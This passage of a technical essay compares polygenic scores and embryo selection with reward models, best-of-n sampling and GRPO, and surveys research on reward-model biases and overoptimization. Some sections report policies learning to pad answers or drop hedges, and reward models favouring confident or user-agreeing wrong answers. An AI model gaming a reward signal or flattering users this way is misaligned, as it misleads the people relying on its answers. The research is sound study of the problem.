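Probes that read the model later retain some accuracy within questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained one on the activity between a model's reasoning and its final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions. They then tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions with ten answers each. Its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the confidence the models stated in words. Its AUROC fell on every set once the comparison was limited to answers to the same question:

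| Question set | Qwen3-14B, all answers | Qwen3-14B, same question | Ministral-3-8B, all answers | Ministral-3-8B, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.919 | 0.723 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.672 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.816 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.628 | 0.555 |

Across all four sets, the within-question value was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, about as good as scoring each answer by how often the model gave it. Accordingly, picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

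Xi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to state the probe's confidence in words. With 16 answers per trivia question, choosing the most confident one raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points over a single answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have raised it by 12.5 points. Choosing by confidence therefore recovered about 24% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for a simple majority vote and 35% for a vote weighted by confidence. Xi and colleagues do not calculate these percentages. Training on the question's average probe score instead of each answer's own score slightly improved calibration on unfamiliar question sets, so the differences between answers to the same question had evidently contributed little to calibration.

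Like a GWAS, this probe was fitted to pooled data, so it gives weight to any feature that distinguishes the questions the model can answer. A prompted judge like Landesberg's is not fitted to its own task, so its loss must have other sources, such as small differences between the answers and a coarse scoring scale.

Information about the question can still help decide how many answers to draw. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty early in an attempt mostly reflects how hard the question is, while the weaker signal about the answer itself is concentrated near the end. They used early certainty to set the number of answers and late certainty to weight the votes. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%, and the models generated 82% less text than with a fixed 256 answers per question.

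### Where the loss is small or reversed

Part of the gap between the two kinds of comparison comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These questions are easy to classify but contribute nothing to comparisons within a question, because there is no choice between correct and incorrect answers. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the score's accuracy at ranking whole questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Two of their four certainty measures still showed a clear gap.

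The loss is also smaller when the target varies mostly within groups. In one of Landesberg's tests, each of 512 mathematics problems had 32 answers marked right or wrong, and only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30, a drop of about a fifth. Recovery was 30%, as the rule predicts.

Holding difficulty constant does not always remove the signal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared correct and incorrect attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, across nine benchmarks and four models. The confidence the models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. These scores are well above most of the within-question results. But the attempts were at different questions, which can differ in topic, wording and other ways even when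 they are equally hard. The genetic equivalent would be to compare unrelated people from families with the same income, which controls for only one of the advantages a home can provide.

A pooled correlation can even understate how well a score chooses. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six reward models lay between prompts. In the human ratings, practically none did. If the target does not vary between prompts, the first term of the identity vanishes, and

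overall r = √W_S × r_within

where W_S is the share of the score's variance within prompts. With the shares from *Poolwise*, the overall correlation would be only 60% to 81% of the within-prompt one. The reward models' differences between prompts act as noise in the pooled figure and cancel when the user picks one answer per prompt.

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem earlier. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the field's annual competition for quality metrics traditionally calculated a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results. The competition used a single pooled correlation in 2021 and reported both kinds in 2022. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that most metrics agree less with human ratings when they compare translations of the same sentence. It suggests this may be because developers train most metrics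 to predict the quality of individual translations, not to rank alternatives.

BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, did better within sentences than across them. This is plausibly because some sentences can be translated well in many wordings, which lowers BLEU for all their translations regardless of quality. Comparing translations of one sentence removes that distortion. Similarly, the education score's association with depressive symptoms doubled in the Norwegian families once the parents' scores were held fixed.

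## Training the score on differences within groups

A polygenic score predicts differences between siblings less accurately largely because researchers fit it to unrelated people, so it gives weight to genetic variants that are more common in well-off families. Developers of reward models mostly avoid this mistake because they usually train on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

### Why the prompt cancels

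For each prompt x, a person chooses between two answers, and the network computes a score r for each. The Bradley–Terry model, the canonical basis for reward models according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

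If the person did choose y₁, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training changes the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 give exactly the same probability and loss. The reason is that any function b(x) that depends only on the prompt drops out of the difference:

[r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

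*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition with the same short proof. A sibling study uses the same subtraction to remove everything a family's children share, so Bradley–Terry training is its counterpart. Giving high scores to all the answers to an easy prompt therefore does not lower a reward model's training loss.

The average score a reward model gives to a prompt's answers is therefore arbitrary, and training on comparisons does not remove differences in this average between prompts. This would explain why *Poolwise* found large differences between prompts in reward models' scores but hardly any in the human ratings.

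Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels only the influences that raise or lower both scores equally. A prompt can also change which of two answers people prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a well-known set of comparisons, one part about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. In these data, the kind of prompt coincides perfectly with the quality people were looking for. A model trained on them cannot separate the two influences, and subtracting the scores doesn't help, because the prompt affects the difference between them. The paper's case study reduces the overlap step by step until the kind of prompt is random.

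### Scores fitted answer by answer

Some developers instead have people or programs rate each answer and train the network to predict the rating. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between rating and prediction, which splits in the same way as a covariance:

squared error = error in prompt averages + error in deviations within prompts

In Landesberg's benchmark, 81% of the variance in the labels was between prompts. A model that predicted each prompt's average label perfectly but gave every answer to a prompt the same score would remove 81% of the squared error and still be useless for best-of-n.

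Unlike an ordinary GWAS, which leaves out the parents, a reward model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn how good answers to that prompt usually are separately from what makes one answer better than another. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a model trained on individual ratings would learn each answer's expected rating, which is also the best basis for ranking answers to the same prompt. The advantage of training on pairs should therefore depend on how much data there is and how hard the prompts' average ratings are to learn.

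The experimental results are also mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs gave better results for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech recordings by quality, but also experiments with Atari games in which neither method was consistently better. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models that grade each step of a solution. Training on pairs lowered the share of incorrect steps that the model accepted only from 67% to 62%.

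Training on pairs also leaves some data unused. *HSRM* (2026) trains a program to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to every correct–incorrect pair for the same problem. Problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect therefore contribute nothing to training. Similarly, a couple's children provide no information about a variant's effect if each parent carries two identical copies of it.

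The difference between the two kinds of information is especially clear for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps. To predict from an unfinished run whether an agent will fail, researchers usually train a program on runs pooled from many tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested such programs on repeated attempts at the same tasks.

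Task difficulty alone gave a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Programs that read the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, and stopping unpromising runs became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. Training on pairs from the same task may raise the within-task AUROC, but it can't add information that is missing from the first steps of a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that prediction improved later in the run.

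### Reinforcement learning against the group average

Developers often use the reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the size of the change depends on an answer's advantage over its group:

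advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a mathematics question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both 0.5, gives the correct attempts an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones −1. Adding ten to all four rewards would not change these advantages. A related method compares each answer with the average of the others. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that, before the division by the standard deviation, the first method's value for an answer is always (K − 1)/K times the second's, where K is the number of answers. For a correct attempt in the example, the two values are 1/2 and 2/3, a ratio of 3/4.

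GRPO uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, even if the rewards come from a model fitted to pooled ratings. But it divides those differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify errors. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. When a reward model scores several answers almost equally, a meaningless difference of 0.02 can change the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

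### Polygenic scores trained within families

Geneticists can also fit the weights of a score within families. Tan and colleagues did this by controlling for the parents' genes. Scores with these weights predicted 24 traits in new samples, and the slope of the prediction generally kept most of its size when the researchers held the parents' scores fixed.

Training on differences within families makes the estimated effects less precise. The sampling variance of a slope is inversely proportional to the number of people multiplied by the variance of the predictor. With random mating, half the genetic variance lies within families, so holding the parents fixed doubles the sampling variance. For education, the estimates of direct effects were as precise as those from an ordinary GWAS of about 47,000 unrelated people, while the estimates of population effects from the same data were as precise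 as those from a GWAS of 91,000.

The family-trained education score explained 1.8% of variance and the ordinary score explained 5.3%, which correspond to slopes of 0.13 and 0.23. If the ordinary score keeps 0.556 of its slope between siblings, the ratio that Okbay and colleagues measured for their score, its δ would be 0.13. The family-trained score would have about the same δ if it lost none of its slope between siblings. On this rough calculation, the ordinary score's advantage among unrelated people would not help a couple choosing an embryo.

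Couples would still do better with today's largest ordinary scores, because researchers have DNA from millions of unrelated people but from far fewer families. The best scores have a β of about 0.42. Even if such a score kept only 0.556 of that, its δ would be 0.23.

Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. They compare an ordinary score with an ideal one whose weights are the true direct effects. With random mating,

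slope of the ordinary score / slope of the ideal score = correlation / ρ

Both slopes come from comparisons that hold the parents' scores fixed. The correlation is between the ideal score and the score an infinitely large ordinary GWAS would produce, so it measures the bias. The number ρ measures the noise from a finite sample and falls to 1 as the sample grows. Together, the two errors lower the slope by about 5% for height and by almost 60% for women's age at first birth, where the correlation is about 0.88 and ρ is about 2.

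On these figures, noise harms the score for age at first birth far more than bias does. This conclusion depends on the correlation, which matches the higher of two estimates by Tan and colleagues. The higher estimate comes from a method that already removes some of the bias from regional and social differences. With their other estimate, 0.495, bias would do about as much harm as noise. In either case, more data from unrelated people would remove only the noise. Tan and colleagues expect family-based weights to become more accurate overall once family samples are large enough, and scores that combine both kinds of weights to be useful well before then.

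### Comparing cousins to gain precision

Siblings are scarce in genetic databases, but more distant relatives are common. In *Genomic-Relatedness Matching Expands Population Coverage, Improves Power, and Reduces Bias*, Jaishankar, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2026) match each person in UK Biobank with their closest available relatives, up to third-degree relatives such as first cousins. They subtract the group's average from the person's trait and variants, then estimate each variant's slope from what remains. For education, including relatives more distant than siblings increased the usable sample from about 40,000 people to 140,000.

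Cousins also differ more from each other genetically than siblings do, which makes the estimates more precise. Across BMI, height and education, the sampling variance was 3.4 to 4.2 times lower than with siblings alone. For education, a study using only siblings would have needed about 237,000 of them to detect associations equally well.

However, cousins share less of what might bias the slopes. They have only one pair of grandparents in common, and subtracting a group's average removes only about 12.5% of the bias from parents' genes affecting children through the home. In a simulation, it removed 37% of the bias that assortative mating causes for education. It removes much more of the bias from regional and ancestral differences, because relatives tend to come from the same places.

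In the real data, the average squared bias was smaller than in an ordinary GWAS for all three traits and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jaishankar and colleagues measured bias relative to the sibling estimates and weighed it against precision with the criterion

total error = θ × sampling variance + (1 − θ) × squared bias

A θ of one half gives the two errors equal weight. For BMI and education, the sibling estimates were preferable only if θ was below about 0.01, which means caring almost exclusively about bias. For height, the estimated bias was so low that the sibling estimates were not preferable at any value of θ.

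The resulting education score had a slope of 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the score by Tan and colleagues. (The 0.08 is lower than the 0.13 implied by an R² of 1.8%, presumably because the sample or the measure of education differed.) For height the slopes were 0.45 and 0.42, and for BMI they were 0.22 and 0.24. The scores that used more distant relatives also predicted differences between American siblings better than the scores from siblings alone, so accepting a little bias improved the comparison that matters for embryo selection.

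Developers of language models need this compromise less because they can generate as many answers to a prompt as they can afford. Human judgements of those answers remain expensive, however.

### What nothing randomises in an answer

Comparing siblings removes what a family shares. Because meiosis is random, the difference between two siblings at one variant is also unrelated to their upbringing and to their variants on other chromosomes. An association between siblings' differences at a variant and in a trait therefore reflects an effect of that variant or of close neighbours on the same chromosome, apart from any effects siblings have on each other.

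When two answers to one prompt differ in length, the longer one may also contain more correct information, because a policy with more information about a subject tends to write more about it. People who prefer the information will then also appear to prefer the length. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's doesn't separate length from information, since both differ within the pair. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that surface features like length predict which answer people chose in the training data. A reward model that uses them is fitting its data correctly, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't stop it from using them.

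*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise a score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by changing one feature of an answer while keeping the question and the answer's substance the same. In one test, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without these words than with them. Adding the words to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

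Fein and colleagues also tested whether the models favoured answers that agreed with the user. They kept only questions on which a model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion by the user. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Length biased the models in different directions. An older model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. The newer models' developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

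Developers can imitate meiosis by building pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs in which one answer is a version of the other made better or worse in one relevant respect. Its theoretical argument assumes that everything else about the answer stays the same. In practice, making an answer more accurate may also make it longer or more confident. With meiosis, nobody has to hold other features constant, because the process is random.

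### When an association is enough

Embryo selection can work even if the variants in a score have no effect themselves. If a variant that doesn't affect height is always inherited with a neighbour that adds height, the score can use either one to predict height. Editing only the first variant into an embryo would not make it taller. Choosing between existing candidates requires only that the features in the score are associated with the target among those candidates, but changing a candidate to raise its score works only if the changed feature affects the target.

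Best-of-n is like embryo selection in this respect, while training a policy on the score is closer to gene editing. Suppose the score is the word count, and a hypothetical policy writes three kinds of answers: short ones of 100 words with two useful facts, long ones of 200 words with four, and, one time in a thousand, padded ones of 400 words with two.

For training, assume a common objective that rewards a high score and penalises departures from the original policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that satisfies it best:

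new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/τ)

A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and heavier training. (Adding b(x) to every score changes nothing here either, because the probabilities for each prompt must sum to 1.)

| Use of the score | Short answers | Long answers | Padded answers | Average number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random answer) | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 2.8 |
| Best of four | 13.0% | 86.6% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
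| Light training (τ = 100) | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 3.3 |
| Heavy training (τ = 20) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 2.0 |

Making an answer longer does not in itself add facts, but long answers usually contain more facts, so choosing the longest of four works well. Light training that rewards length works for the same reason. Heavy training makes almost every answer a padded one, a kind that was rare under the original policy and is long without containing more facts. The result is worse than a random answer from the original policy. Choosing and training therefore differ in degree, since the longest of thousands of answers would also tend to be padded.

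Removing one misleading feature from the score may not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score. As they increased the penalty from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both at their original levels. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, so the length penalty trains the model to drop expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to penalise anyway.

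The same researchers re-examined a published method that corrects scores for length across all prompts together. The method lowered the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, all four newer reward models had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three the correlation was stronger than before. In a similar test, Fein and colleagues had found a within-prompt correlation averaging only 0.10 before any correction. Most of the pooled correlation apparently came from differences between prompts, so a correction large enough to remove it was too large for answers to the same prompt.

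Fein and colleagues instead removed the direction in the reward models' internal activity that separated wordy from concise answers to the same question. This lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems with 64 candidates each, however, best-of-n accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had evidently caused few of the wrong choices.

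A test on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction is safe for training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another that starts from a different distribution of answers, even though its results on every such test are identical in both cases. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

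### Averaging over cohorts and reward models

Combining several imperfect sources can remove some of these errors. If each source's error has a shared part with variance C and an independent part with variance E, the average of m sources has an error variance of

C + E/m

Adding sources reduces only the second term. The education data show both terms. Tan and colleagues found that pooling cohorts raised the correlation between direct and population effects from 0.547 to 0.689. If the correlation is r, the part of the population effects unrelated to the direct effects has 1/r² − 1 times the variance of the part that follows them. This ratio is 2.3 for a single cohort and 1.1 after pooling, so pooling removed about half of the error.

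If 16 equally large cohorts had independent errors, pooling them would have removed 94% of the error variance and raised the correlation to 0.93. Assuming equal size, the shared error C comes to 1.0 and the independent error E to 1.3. Even an unlimited number of similar cohorts would then raise the correlation only to about 0.70. This calculation is rough because the real cohorts differ greatly in size. If they were equivalent to only four equal cohorts, the limit would be 0.77.

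A reward-model ensemble averages the scores of several reward models and has the same limitation. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, one favored long answers and others penalized them, so averaging would partly offset these biases. It wouldn't remove the bias toward confident wrong answers, which all five had. Three of the five also shared a training process and differed only in the language model they started from. The scores of such models may agree closely because the models share the same errors, just as British cohorts share much of the same social geography.

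## When more candidates make the result worse

In the formula for the gain from embryo selection, i_n × σ × δ, a weak slope makes the gain small but never negative, and each extra candidate still adds something. With some scores, however, extra candidates eventually lower the expected target. Whether this happens depends on the function

m(s) = expected target of a candidate with score s

The winner's score tends to rise with n. If m(s) rises over the whole range, more candidates always help on average. If m(s) falls above some score, enough candidates will push the winner's score past that point.

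The earlier example of choosing answers by word count has such a turning point. The rare padded answers were the longest but contained only two useful facts. The longest of four answers contained 3.7 facts on average. The longest of 1,000 would average 2.7, slightly fewer than a random answer, because 63% of such batches would include a padded one.

### Normal error shrinks the gain

Suppose that the proxy is the target plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the standard result for this case:

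m(s) = s × (variance of target) / (variance of target + variance of error)

This is a straight line with a positive slope. If the two variances are both 1, the expected target rises by half of any increase in score. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of ten candidates has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and an expected target of 1.09. The best of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected target of 2.29.

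A much worse proxy only makes the line flatter. If the error's standard deviation is three times the target's, a tenth of the winner's score advantage is real, and the winner's expected target value is about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten candidates and 1.0 with 1,000. Adding candidates makes the score overstate the winner's quality by more, but the expected quality still rises.

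### Heavy-tailed error can cancel it

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Rescaled to a variance of 1, it has the density

f(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)²)

An error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 draws from this distribution, compared with once in 10²³ draws from a normal distribution with the same variance.

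With this error and a standard normal target, m(s) rises to about 1.5 at a score of 3, then falls to 1.0 at a score of 5, 0.4 at 10 and 0.2 at 20. A score of 10 is hardly ever due to an excellent candidate, because a target of even 5 is far rarer than an error of 10. Nearly all candidates with such a score are ordinary ones with a huge error. Numerical integration gives the winner's expected target:

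| Candidates (n) | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error, same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

The proxy's correlation with the target is 0.71 in both columns. With ten candidates, selection works slightly better with the heavy-tailed error, because most of its values are closer to zero than those of a normal error. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates therefore can't show whether selecting from thousands is safe.

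Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. Let V be the target and X the error. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that two further conditions hold:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X

tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞, for some p > 1

The first condition, slightly stronger than heavy tails, means that a very large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them. The second means that the target's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. The conclusion is

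E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so candidates above a very high threshold are no better on average than random ones. Best-of-n is similar to setting a threshold, because the winner usually scores near the level that one candidate in n exceeds.

A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. Suppose the error X is independent of the target V, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected target above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

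The error's independence from V matters as much as its tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet almost all very high scores come from candidates with V between −1 and 1, so extreme selection never finds the candidates with the highest V. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected target. The argument still holds, but the limit should be 1, because among the candidates with noisy scores, those with V near 1 need the smallest errors to score very high.

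Something similar can happen with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups' scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for right and wrong answers respectively. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

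n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. This small reduction in spread turns a score that fails in everyday use into one that few users would ever see fail.

### How far best-of-n moves from ordinary answers

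Researchers often plot the target against the distance between the selected answers and the original policy instead of against n. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / P₀(y)]

where P₀(y) is the probability of an answer under the original policy and P(y) its probability after selection or training. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

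KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we replace each answer's score by its rank u, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer, and the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. Their average ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for 100, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

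The derivation is exact when the ranks are continuous. A language model has a finite set of possible answers, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is then only an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy gives two answers with equal probability, selection can at most make it always give the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

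The formula is nearly exact if the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n candidates. If no answer has a probability above δ (which here does not mean the direct effect), the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 100 candidates and a δ of one in a million, the overstatement is at most 0.02 nats.

If the error is normal and independent, plotting the target against the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, should give a nearly straight line. For large n, the selection intensity is roughly √(2 ln n) and d is roughly √(ln n), so their ratio changes little. A curve that bends downwards suggests that something besides independent normal error is involved.

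The divergence is less useful as a safety limit. Developers often penalise it during training to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the original policy's answers are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score and otherwise answers as the original policy does.

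### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the target changes under heavy selection. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to select answers or to train a language model, and checked the results with the gold model.

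The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold score, measured from the original policy's average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second curve also fits methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

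Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were four times β, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or about 150 candidates. It would fall back to the level of a random answer at d = 4, or about 24 million candidates. Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be hard to notice in ordinary use.

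The experiment included the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher (0.90 instead of 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question can therefore fall and rise again as candidates are added, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

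Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and the downward bend β shrank. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not.

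The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach a given gold score, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

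Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to ordinary noise and the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, much like the padded answers in the word-count example. Kwa and colleagues tested another possible explanation, heavy-tailed error, and found little sign of it in two open reward models. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were approximately normally distributed. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, the best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model would practically never have written it. They think dependence between error and target explains the decline better, though OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

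### Newer reward models

The decline also appears when answers are judged by correctness rather than by another model's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with an OpenAssistant reward model. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512. The last two columns use a correction described below.

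| Questions | Reward model, highest | Reward model, n = 512 | With correction, highest | With correction, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The reward model dates from 2023, but on GSM8K it did better than two newer models of similar size.

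Yano and colleagues tested six more recent reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per combination. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more varied scores, and their theory predicts that accuracy eventually falls under these conditions. As n grew, accuracy rose and then fell in part of the data, levelled off elsewhere, and in some cases kept rising. The problem therefore persists with recent reward models, though not on every task.

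Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found similarly large differences between 14 open reward models on mathematics problems with 1,024 answers each. They measured the gap between the proxy and target curves as the area between them divided by the area under the target curve. Models with a smaller gap gave better results in best-of-64 selection and in reinforcement learning. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the target curve fell, because the gap is also large when the target rises slowly and the proxy rises much faster.

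Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest successor to the 2022 experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any n. That peak rose linearly with √(ln M), and the fit explained 95% to 99% of its variation. The peak therefore rises slowly as data is added, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln M) by only 40%.

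Their explanation is itself a best-of-n argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the gold scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, no use of the comparisons can gain more than

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

which is roughly the gain from picking the best of the 2pM relevant answers. This limit explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. A chooser who knew what the comparisons could and could not show would stop at the limit, while best-of-n goes on selecting for the proxy's errors.

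*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs theoretical cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best possible policy by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the original policy's answers. Quadrupling the number of candidates doubles this minimum shortfall. These are worst cases, designed so that the reward model's errors fall on answers that best-of-n will find.

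*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the target can change as candidates are added: it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues show that adding a second candidate improves accuracy only if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the direction depends on the tails of the score distributions. A test with two candidates can therefore give the opposite result from a test with 10,000.

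### Stopping early and choosing less strictly

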